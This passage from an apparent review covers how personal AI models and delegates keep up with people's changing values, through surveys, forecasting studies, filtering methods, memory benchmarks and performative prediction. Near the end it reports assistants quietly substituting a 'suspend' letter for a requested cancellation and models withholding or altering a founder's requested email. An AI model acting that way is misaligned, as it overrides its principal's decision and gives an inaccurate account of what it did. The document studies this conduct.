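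These simulated people were built from demographic profiles and invented details, and a full personal record might make their answers steadier. Even so, a personal model's consistency doesn't show how consistent its principal is. If the model answers differently in March and June, the difference may come only from random sampling. Setting the randomness to zero would remove most of the disagreement, but the model would then keep giving the same answer even if its principal had changed completely.

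### Changing only the age of the record

Measuring the effect of age alone on a personal model would require building several models of each person from records that cover the same topics at the same length but end at different dates, then testing them all on the same later answers. None of the experiments above does this with a language model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) comes close by scoring predictions against answers from two survey waves. But it uses Twin-2K-500, whose last wave repeats earlier questions as a retest, so the comparison mostly measures noise.

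The survey by Lin and colleagues does allow the comparison for the persistence baseline. Copying people's September answers predicted their November answers with an error of 29.10 points, while copying their October answers gave an error of 24.84. Noise alone would make the two errors equal, because random moods in September and October would differ from November's by the same amount. Unless people answered more carelessly in September, the extra error means that their confidence really changed between September and October, which was the quiet month.

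ConsumerSim applied two months of news to the September answers, which reduced the forecast error to 27.72. Asking people again in October improved the forecast about three times as much.

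## How well people predict their own future values

Someone who approves a delegate for the next ten years is predicting that they will still agree with its decisions at the end. Someone who signs instructions now for medical care they may need in old age is making a similar prediction. If people could foresee how their values would change, they could tell the delegate in advance, and an early cutoff would matter less. The evidence suggests they mostly can't. When a survey asked Americans to predict their satisfaction with life about a decade ahead, their predictions were less accurate than assuming it would stay the same.

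### The end of history illusion

The best-known evidence comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They tended to believe that they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future.

In the personality survey, 7,519 adults first described themselves on a ten-item questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier (the reporters) or as they expected to in ten years (the predictors). They compared predictors with reporters ten years older, so that both described change over the same decade of life. For example, 30-year-old predictors and 40-year-old reporters both described the decade between 30 and 40. Reporters described more change than predictors expected, by about the same margin at every age.

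Another 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, and again reported more past change than they predicted for the future. This gap narrowed with age but was still there among people over 50. A third group of 7,130 said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of vacation had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. They also reported more past change than they predicted for the future.

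The last survey asked 170 people about concert tickets. Some named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years. Their answers averaged $129. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. Their answers averaged $80.

### Faulty memories and best guesses

These surveys compare predictions with memories, and the memories could be wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that respondents who reported past changes may have exaggerated how much they had changed.

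Quoidbach and colleagues compared their participants' answers with data from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two sets of MIDUS scores reached 0.52. For participants who recalled their past personalities, current and recalled scores reached 0.51, so their memories seemed about right. For those who predicted their future personalities, current and expected scores reached 0.65, so they seemed to expect too little change.

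Jarrett objects that MIDUS used a different questionnaire, but noise is a bigger problem. MIDUS participants answered on two occasions, whereas a predictor gave both sets of answers in one sitting. If the MIDUS scores had a reliability of 0.8, the agreement without noise would be roughly 0.52 ÷ 0.8, or 0.65, which is what the predictors expected. In that case the reporters were wrong, because they remembered more change than had taken place.

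The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) illustrates. Someone scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move 15 points over ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. Their best single prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65. A researcher who subtracts the current score from the predicted one will wrongly conclude that the person expects no change.

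The same applies to the questions about preferences. Ellenberg's point, according to an article on Big Think, is that a person can without contradiction answer "yes" when asked whether they will change a lot and "no" when asked about each of five specific changes. Suppose someone thinks that each of their five preferences has a 40% chance of changing. Their best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so they predict no changes, although they expect two on average and are 92% sure of at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). Ten years later, people like them will report an average of two changes, so the survey would find a large gap even though nobody had made a mistake.

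Quoidbach and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or would change over the next ten. That question doesn't require anyone to guess a direction, and people still expected less change than others recalled. But the comparison still depends on memory. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* also reports that when commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data, the effect largely disappeared in the parts that could be analysed correctly.

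The concert prices avoid Ellenberg's objection because a price should already reflect the chance that a fan's taste will change. A fan who would pay $130 if they still loved the band and $30 if they didn't should offer $80 if they think the two are equally likely. However, Jarrett notes that people looking back have information they couldn't have had in advance. Their old favourites may have released poor albums since, or they may have seen the band several times already. The survey also didn't require anyone to pay the price they named.

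### Predictions checked a year later

A better test is to record people's predictions and compare them with their later ratings. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. At the start, participants rated their personalities and the importance of ten values, and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings.

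When change in either direction is counted, participants predicted much less of it than their ratings later showed, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than had occurred, by 0.51 standard deviations. Critics of the 2013 surveys had suspected the opposite, that people's memories exaggerated past change.

Noise probably accounts for some of both figures, since the only measure that didn't follow the general pattern was less noisy than one that did. The exception was a ten-item personality questionnaire with a two-week retest correlation of 0.92. The shorter questionnaire, which followed the pattern, had a retest correlation of 0.80.

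Noise can't explain the errors in direction so easily, because it averages out across a group. On most measures, about as many participants declined as improved, but on average they had expected to improve. In the year-long study, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points out of 100, but dropped by 12.3. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1. Grouping people by outcome makes any forecast look worse, but the forecasts were also too optimistic across the whole sample.

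The pattern for values was similar. A separate group had said they would be pleased if nine of the ten values became more important to them and displeased if those values became less important. Participants failed to foresee such declines, in which they came to care less about things such as achievement or benevolence. This error is also a problem for someone instructing a delegate, because the delegate would go on pursuing goals that the person had stopped caring about.

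Both samples consisted of people in their early twenties, and no comparable study has followed older adults' predictions of their own values over a decade. Some expectations of stability may also be well founded. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait. That is close to how the average person develops, so they may have been applying common beliefs about how people change with age. But people can't use such beliefs to predict how they will differ from the average, and the beliefs can be wrong about the average too. Wright and colleagues note that people tend to expect their well-being to change while their personality stays relatively fixed, yet in the researchers' data the two changed by similar amounts over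 the lifespan.

### Projection bias

Economists have studied a related error in predictions about tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In its simplest form, their model is:

predicted future taste = (1 − α) × true future taste + α × present taste

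α measures how far people's predictions fall short when their tastes change. It ranges from 0, where they predict their future tastes perfectly, to 1, where they assume their tastes will stay the same. The model doesn't describe how tastes change.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate it with a 1998 experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack:

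| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chooses when full | 56% | 26% |

When workers chose in the same state in which they would eat, their choices presumably matched their tastes. In that case, hungry workers picked unhealthy snacks 78% of the time and full workers 26%. Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should then have picked unhealthy snacks 26% of the time, but they did so 42% of the time, so they adjusted too little for the change in hunger. Solving the formula gives α = (42 − 26) ÷ (78 − 26), or about 0.3. For full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry, it gives (78 − 56) ÷ (78 − 26), or about 0.4.

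The same formula can be applied to values. Take the person who at 25 would have moved anywhere for a higher salary. Suppose that an extra $5,000 a year would be enough at 25 to make them live far from their family, but at 40 it would take $45,000. With α at 0.4, their prediction at 25 is:

0.6 × $45,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $29,000

Suppose someone foresees that family will matter more to them, and tells their delegate to turn down any distant job that pays less than $29,000 extra. When the person is 40, the delegate accepts one that pays $35,000 extra, and the person is dismayed.

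Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the bias in real purchases of cold-weather items. If cold weather makes people overestimate how much they will want a winter coat, they should return more of the coats they order on cold days. The researchers estimate that the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent when the day of the order is 30°F colder. The effect is modest, but one day's weather influenced customers who had already lived through many winters. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* finds that, in more than forty million vehicle transactions, the weather at the time of purchase similarly affected whether people chose a convertible or a four-wheel drive.

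People have many chances to learn how hunger and cold weather affect their tastes, because both come and go. A lasting change in values may happen only once, which gives people less to learn from. The formula also can't describe people who predict change in the wrong direction, such as the students who expected to improve and then declined. At any value of α, a weighted mix of present and future lies between the two, so the formula can describe people who foresee too little change but not these students.

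### Forecasts of future feelings

People also misjudge how they will feel, often because they underestimate how well they will adapt. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated life on long-term kidney dialysis at 0.39 on average, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The gap widened in later work with more precise scales, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because patients use the scale differently, for example by counting a good day on dialysis for more than a healthy person would. People waiting for a kidney transplant also mispredicted their own well-being. A year later, those who had received one were doing less well than they had predicted, and those who hadn't were doing better.

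Researchers disagree about how large such errors are in ordinary life, and both sides of the main argument use the same MIDUS data. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared the predictions of 2,390 people with their ratings about nine years later. They concluded that most people had either been accurate or expected too much change.

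In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that average satisfaction stays level only because some people's rises cancel out other people's falls, and that individuals change more than they expect. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) repeated the calculation and agreed that people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and experienced a change of 0.97. But they found that only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much.

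A difference of 0.15 points is too small to be conclusive. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.75, noise would make two ratings differ by about 0.8 points on average, even among people whose satisfaction hadn't changed. The direction of the errors is again more convincing. Participants in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

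Culture also affects how people see their own change. American adults recalled 0.34 points more change in life satisfaction over the past decade than they expected over the next, compared with 0.16 points for Japanese adults. Americans tended to remember their past as worse than the present, while Japanese adults remembered theirs as slightly better. This suggests that part of the gap between recalled and expected change comes from a wish to think well of one's present self, and that the strength of this wish varies across cultures.

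### The person, the model and the old answer

To find out whether a person or a personal model better predicts the person's later answers, researchers would have to ask people for forecasts, build models of them on the same day, and score both years later. Nobody seems to have done this. But the correlations that Harris and Busseri report do allow a comparison between people's forecasts and the persistence baseline:

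| Used to predict life satisfaction at the last survey | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The person's forecast, nine years earlier | 0.36 |
| The person's rating at the time of the forecast | 0.52 |
| The person's rating nine years before that | 0.45 |

Even a rating from 18 years earlier was a better guide than the person's own forecast. Averaging the two old ratings would have raised the correlation to about 0.57. The forecasts were off by 1.8 points on the scale and the persistence baseline by 1.5, using a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

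The forecasts might still have improved on predictions from the old ratings alone. Among people who gave the same rating at the time of the forecast, the partial correlation between forecast and outcome works out at about 0.07. It rises to about 0.11 after also allowing for age, since older people were too gloomy and younger people too hopeful. But life satisfaction is hard to forecast because it depends on illnesses, divorces and other events that nobody can predict. People may predict their values better because they have more control over them.

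Personal models are also much worse than a person's old answers at predicting new ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses the Twin-2K-500 data to examine the lasting part of people's answers that is specific to both the person and the question. Earlier answers to the same questions predicted more than half of it. A language model given the rest of each person's record, but not those answers, predicted about a tenth, and fine-tuned models predicted less. This result concerns how well the models represented people at the time, not drift.

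A model given someone's old answer can match the baseline by copying it, but predicting changes is harder. ConsumerSim's partial correlation with individual changes in economic confidence was 0.089 over eight weeks, and the figure for people's forecasts of their own satisfaction was about 0.07 over nine years. The questions and time spans differ too much to say which predicted better, but both correlations are too weak to identify who would change.

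## Ways to keep the model up to date

Since neither people nor models can reliably predict who will change, a personal model needs new evidence to keep up. A builder can retrain it on recent outputs, give recent outputs more weight, store dated notes, keep a running estimate of the person's values, or ask the person again. With every method, it is hard to tell whether a new answer reflects a bad day or a change of mind.

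### Dropping or discounting old answers

The simplest method is a moving window, in which the builder retrains the model or rewrites its prompt every few months, using only outputs from the last few years. This drops any view the person hasn't expressed in that time, even if they still hold it. Recent outputs may also include messages the model wrote as the person's delegate, in which case it is partly learning from its own output.

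A short window leaves too few answers to average out moods, while a long one retains values the person has given up. Suppose someone answers the same question once a year, each answer has a noise variance of 0.25, and random drift adds 0.06 to the variance each year. If the model averages the last n answers, its average squared error just after the latest one is:

error = 0.25 ÷ n + 0.06 × (n − 1)(2n − 1) ÷ 6n

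The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows, and the second is drift, which increases.

| Answers in the window | Error if drift adds 0.06 a year | Error if drift adds 0.40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.17 |

Four answers work best for the slow value and two for the fast one, so no single window suits a person who has both.

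*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that left a shared project and returned after others had changed it. In one test, agents that returned with an empty memory had none of the information that was still valid. In another, agents that kept their whole old memory rejected at most 1% of the outdated information.

Weighting recent outputs more heavily avoids a sudden cut-off:

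new estimate = old estimate + g × (new answer − old estimate)

If g is 0.5, the latest answer counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. An offhand remark from yesterday then outweighs a considered statement from last year, which makes predictions worse for settled attitudes, like most of those Kiley and Vaisey studied. The weight g is also the same whether the previous answer came last week or six years ago.

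### A running estimate and a rule for asking again

A filter solves the problem of the fixed weight by tracking how uncertain the estimate is. The simplest version, a basic Kalman filter, keeps an estimate of the person's value and an uncertainty, which is the estimate's expected squared error. Between answers, the estimate stays the same and the uncertainty grows:

uncertainty = starting uncertainty + yearly drift × years

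When the person answers, the filter updates both numbers:

share = uncertainty ÷ (uncertainty + noise)

new estimate = old estimate + share × (answer − old estimate)

new uncertainty = (1 − share) × uncertainty

A sensible time to ask the person again is when the model's uncertainty equals the noise in a fresh answer. Suppose that noise is 0.25, and the model's uncertainty starts at 0.10 and grows by 0.06 a year, roughly the rate at which error first builds up when values have a year-to-year correlation of 0.97. The uncertainty then reaches 0.25 after (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ 0.06, or 2.5 years.

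Say the value is how much career success matters to someone, on a scale where 0 is the average person's rating. The old estimate is 0.8 and the new answer is 0.2. The share is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), or one half, so the estimate moves halfway, to 0.5. The uncertainty falls to 0.125, and the next question is due about 2.1 years later.

If drift adds 0.40 a year instead, the uncertainty reaches 0.25 after 0.15 ÷ 0.40 of a year, or about four and a half months. After that, questions are due at intervals of just under four months.

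The threshold of 0.25 is a choice about how much of the person's time to use. Under these assumptions, every answer reduces the uncertainty, and even one given on the first day would cut it from 0.10 to about 0.07. The person might reasonably accept more questions about medical treatment than about holidays.

### A bad day or a change of mind

The filter works well only if the builder has good figures for noise and drift, and few such figures exist for people's values. Suppose the true noise is 0.25 but the builder assumes 0.05. When the uncertainty reaches 0.25, the filter will move the estimate 83% of the way to a new answer, so one bad day could change what a delegate does for the next two years. If the builder assumes noise of 1.00, the estimate will move only 20% of the way, and the model will be slow to follow a real change.

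Even when the figures are right, the filter is slow to catch up with a sudden change of view. Suppose the person's value drops by 2 units just before a scheduled question. On average, the filter will move the estimate by 1 unit after that answer and by half a unit after the next one, two years later. The model would still be half a unit off after the person had stated their new view twice.

An unusually large gap between an answer and the model's estimate is a reason to ask again. In this example, the typical gap is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.7, and a gap of 2 or more should occur by chance only about once in 200 answers. After a gap that large, the system could repeat the question a few days later. If the first answer reflected a mood, the second will probably be closer to the old estimate. If the person gives the same answer twice, the model should move most of the way to that answer at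 once. Repeating the question after a few days won't detect a mood that lasts for months, such as grief.

### Changes that nobody announces

A filter like this needs numerical answers to a repeated question, but most of what people tell an AI assistant comes in passing remarks. Many assistants therefore save dated notes from each conversation and search them when a new request comes in, leaving the language model itself unchanged. This can work well when people say that something has changed. Xiong and colleagues found that their more elaborate method brought no consistent gain when new information explicitly replaced the old.

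*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios to test changes that people don't announce. In each, a later remark implies that an earlier one is no longer true. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. An assistant should be able to work out that the user has stopped cycling, even though they never say so.

The researchers probed each scenario in three ways, hiding the two remarks in a long history of other conversations. In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, including the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%:

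| Kind of probe | Example | Same fact | Knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither remark | Suggest how to commute this week | 71% | 55% |

Memory programs often store the relevant notes but fail to update them. LightMem, the best existing memory program in the test, found the relevant old note 60.5% of the time when new evidence arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks which old notes still hold as each new remark comes in. With the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

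Scores have since improved. In August 2026, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He) reported 73.6% for a system that checks each drafted reply against what has changed in the user's life. The system scored 87.9% when given all three probes together, an advantage a real assistant wouldn't have. In September, Xiong and colleagues reached 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash on a version of the knock-on scenarios they had adapted for agents rejoining a team.

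Marking an old note as inactive is safer than deleting it, because the change may be temporary. A broken leg, for example, doesn't change how much someone likes cycling, and a program that deleted the note about cycling would be wrong again once the leg healed. In *EvalMem* (2026), another test of memory programs, accuracy was lowest, at 47.3%, on cases in which a change was later reversed.

### When a life event changes a preference

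It is harder to infer how a life event changes someone's preferences than to see that a broken leg will stop them cycling to work. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this inference with six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice but never says so. The model has to choose which of five replies she would now like best, and one of the five fits her old preference.

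The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The average was only 26%, partly because the researchers had removed questions that any of five models could answer without the conversations. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, but by an average of 2.7 points, so most of the difficulty had other causes.

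On a sample of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points compared with the conversations alone, so their main difficulty was working out how the preference had changed rather than finding the evidence.

Giving Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten most recent messages instead of the full history lowered its accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.8%. Search programs did about as badly, since a message about a promotion, for example, has little in common with a question about conversational style. One program found the key conversation slightly less often than random selection would have.

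### Writing the estimate in words

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, combine stored notes with the idea behind the filter. They describe how an assistant's beliefs about a user should change:

b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) × ∫ p(z_t | z_(t−1)) b_(t−1)(z_(t−1)) dz_(t−1)

z_t stands for the user's preferences at time t, and o_t is their latest remark or choice. The belief b_t gives a probability to each possible set of preferences. The integral carries the previous probabilities forward, allowing for drift in the preferences, and p(o_t | z_t) then gives more weight to preferences that would make the latest remark or choice likely. The numerical filter is a simple case of this equation.

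Nobody can calculate this for everything a person might care about, so HabitusMem uses the equation only as a guide. A trained language model reads the user's history and current request, then writes short records for the assistant. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded or withdrawn. For instance, a record based on an order for oat milk might cover only one delivery.

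On PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test that includes changing preferences, two assistants using HabitusMem scored 53.7% and 48.4%. Each scored nearly five points higher than with the next-best memory system, but a few points lower than when given the full history.

Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from tracking what is current. Training the system without the evidence, scope and status labels lowered its score by less than two points, while hiding the user's current request from the model that writes the records lowered it by about 14. When a PersonaMem-v2 history was too long, the system also kept the beginning rather than the end, where recent changes would appear.

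### Knowing a preference without acting on it

An up-to-date record is of little use if the model doesn't act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, checking whether each system could recall a preference and whether it acted on it. For example, a system might correctly say that a user has a pollen allergy, then plan a spring picnic without taking the allergy into account. The best system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Systems were least likely to act on preferences about health and therapy.

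Feng and colleagues then examined 722 such failures by Mem0, a popular memory program. Even when they gave the language model each preference in a plain sentence, its replies failed to follow the preference in 16% of cases. Sun and He found a similar problem with 120 questions from HorizonBench. Even with each change written explicitly in the stored notes, only 31% of replies reflected the current preference. That rose to 46% after their system checked and revised the drafts.

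How the system presents a preference also matters. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a short standing profile of the user. An assistant followed 64% of the preferences that reached it through this system, but only 3.3% when they were in the full conversation history. A test of whether a delegate is up to date should therefore have it make decisions, not just describe its principal.

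### Invented users and real values

These tests use invented users. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people whose preferences emerge over time, and found that memory systems struggled to keep a coherent picture of them. The researchers can score answers exactly because they, or their language models, decide what each user wants and when that changes.

Most of the changes also concern circumstances and tastes, such as a new address, an injury or a preferred style of conversation. As in the example of the eggs, the broken leg is a missing fact rather than a change in values. Someone who comes to care more about family than salary may have no injury or promotion to mention, and may not mention the change at all. A system that misses the scripted changes would probably miss a change in values too, but a high score wouldn't show that it could detect one.

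Li, Paranjape and colleagues collected data from 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. Each participant chose six preferences that an event might affect. In 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of those ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't subtract the movement that would have occurred anyway, so the real effect of the events may be smaller.

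An assistant that assumed a major shift after every life event would therefore usually be wrong. Yet when three annotators saw a simulated user's old preference and life event, a majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. They may have agreed on the typical effect of such an event, which doesn't reliably predict how it changed a particular person.

The study also asked about values, including willingness to take risks and to make sacrifices for others. Participants predicted their own later ratings as well, so other researchers could use the data to compare these predictions with a model's. However, most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, and 13 weeks is too short to show slow changes.

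### The cost of asking

Asking the person again avoids guessing their values from events. But it takes their time, and the answers are still noisy. It also misses changes on any topic the builder didn't think to ask about.

Assistants are not yet good at judging when a question is worth asking. Sun and He's system sometimes asked users to confirm a fact when nothing relevant had changed. Depending on the situation, AI judges rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. Removing the questions lowered the system's score on the *STALE* scenarios by only 1.3 points.

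People also differ in how often they want an assistant to check with them, and this can change after a bad experience, such as the assistant sending a message too soon. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether assistants could learn such preferences from four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than no memory at all. One that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in the wrong contexts, for example by extending a preference about work to personal life.

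Using the filter to set the schedule would at least make the number of questions the person has to answer predictable. For 50 separate values, the rule above would eventually require about 24 questions a year if the values drifted by 0.06 a year, and 160 if they drifted by 0.40. A model that had learned how the person's values are related could need fewer questions, because each answer would also reduce its uncertainty about related values.

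## How a delegate can change the person it copies

Every method of updating a model treats the person's new answers as independent evidence. Once the model acts as a delegate, those answers are no longer independent of it, because its choices affect what the person sees and does next, and so what they come to want. A delegate can then appear to be keeping up with changes in the person's preferences when its own choices are causing them.

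### From the old record to the next one

Suppose Tom lets a delegate handle his donations. Before the cutoff he gave mostly to animal charities, but he has since become more interested in global health. The delegate keeps giving to animal shelters, which send Tom newsletters about rescued dogs. At the end of the year, the builder retrains the model on Tom's donations, most of which the delegate made.

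The newsletters may make Tom care more about dogs again, which would move his values back toward those the model copied. Even if they don't, his record contains a year of donations he never chose. He also no longer decides each month where the money should go, so he has fewer chances to notice that he would now choose differently.

If a delegate had cast Blackmun's votes and he had stopped reading the appeals, he might never have had the experience that led to his *Callins* dissent. People seem to have some sense of this loss. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) finds that people decide what to hand over to AI based partly on the value of doing an activity themselves.

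### Agreement without learning

Say Tom now wants 40% of his donations to go to animals, while the model's figure is 80%. The model never changes, but each month Tom closes a tenth of the gap:

gap after n months = 40 × 0.9^n

After ten months, about 35% of the gap remains (0.9^10), so the model's error has fallen from 40 points to 14 even though the model hasn't learned anything.

| | Tom's figure | Model's figure | Gap |
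|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Ten months later, if only Tom moves | 66% | 80% | 14 |
| Ten months later, if only the model moves | 40% | 54% | 14 |
| Ten months later, if each closes a tenth of the gap a month | 58% | 62% | 4 |

A test that measures only accuracy gives the same result whether Tom moved toward the model or the model moved toward Tom. The model appears most accurate when both move, but by then Tom has moved nearly halfway to the model's old figure.

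The same pull can hide drift. Suppose Tom and the model both start at 80%, and that without a delegate Tom's figure would fall by half a point a month, reaching 50% after five years. If the delegate's influence closes a tenth of any gap each month, the gap levels off at 5 points, where the pull cancels the drift. After five years Tom is at 75%, and the model seems almost up to date. The rate of a tenth a month is illustrative, since the real rate is unknown.

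Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review research on predictions that affect what they predict. They divide a new model's error into two parts:

error in use = error on people as they are now + change in error from the model's effect on people

A model that influences the people it predicts can reduce its error in two ways. It can learn, by fitting the existing data better, or it can do what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, by changing people's behavior so that it is easier to predict. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data it helped produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never give a reason to replace the model, even if a better one exists.

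### A record full of the delegate's own choices

Suppose the delegate makes 90% of Tom's donations and would match only 60% of those he makes himself. If the builder tests it on the whole record, it matches all of its own donations and scores 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60%, or 96%.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommender systems that retrain on choices their own recommendations have influenced. The 100 simulated users had fixed tastes, yet their choices became more alike, with no matching gain in how much they valued what they chose. So a record of someone's choices can narrow even when the person hasn't changed. Chaney and colleagues also warn that tests on such data favour systems similar to the one that produced it.

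Something similar can happen in conversation. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its notes, 38% of its replies stated or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier conversation. Users mostly didn't object. The language model writing the notes was told to record only what the user said, but it also recorded details that the assistant had introduced and the user hadn't corrected. Few of the details kept from earlier conversations were wrong, but wrong ones became entrenched if users didn't correct them. The details were facts such as age and occupation, which are easier to correct than a mistaken account of someone's values.

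Notes can also overstate what someone said. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested sixteen language models, and in 38.8% of runs the model wrote a note that gave a user's claim more authority than the user had. If Tom remarks in passing that he might give to the local shelter, a note could record that as a standing preference.

### Comparison groups

To separate tracking from influence, a researcher could model everyone in a study, keep a frozen copy of each model, and let a randomly chosen half of the people use their models as delegates. The other half would never see their models' predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect them. After ten months, people like Tom who had no delegate would still be 40 points from their frozen models, while those with one would be 14 points away, so the delegate's influence would be 26 points.

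Another test is to alter the model's predictions on purpose. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments of this kind. Viewers saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched it, and then rated it themselves. When the researchers altered the prediction, viewers' ratings moved in the same direction, in proportion to the alteration. Tracking can't explain that result, because the alteration didn't come from anything the viewers had thought or done.

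*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows how misleading the results can be without a comparison group. In an imaginary investment exercise, 360 people used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting a startup. They later decided to withdraw their money and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. It instead gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Of those 60 people, 45 sent the letter, and 42 said at the end that they wanted a suspension.

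Of the people whose assistant substituted a different letter, 42 (70%) ended up wanting a suspension. Among the 60 people whose assistant wrote the letter they asked for, 26 (43%) also wanted one. The substitution therefore accounts for about 27 percentage points of the 70. People who received the substituted letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had tried to change their mind than people who received the letter they had requested.

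Yang scripted the assistant's replies in that experiment, but real models can behave similarly. In one test, a founder talked with six models about the company's plan to go public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the 90 replies carried out the decision. Another 36 announced a pause or delay instead, and 45 withheld the email. A delegate that does this favors the principal's old view over their new one.

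An experience can change what people choose next even if they didn't want it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Talking to the AI for five minutes made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

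### Less variety in delegated choices

As with survey answers, a delegate is most accurate if it always picks the person's most likely choice. But if someone watches a comedy on 70% of evenings and a drama on the rest, this delegate picks a comedy every time, so the person stops watching dramas.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether AI agents narrow people's choices in this way. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, they drew 50 pairs of pages the user already followed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked one page from each pair, either as a generic agent with no information about the user or as a personalized agent given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

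In a second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items each from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts. A generic agent and a personalized one, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose from the same lists. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the baseline or from people's own choices, in standard deviations:

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
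| Facebook pages: how unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: spread across categories | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: variety in followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
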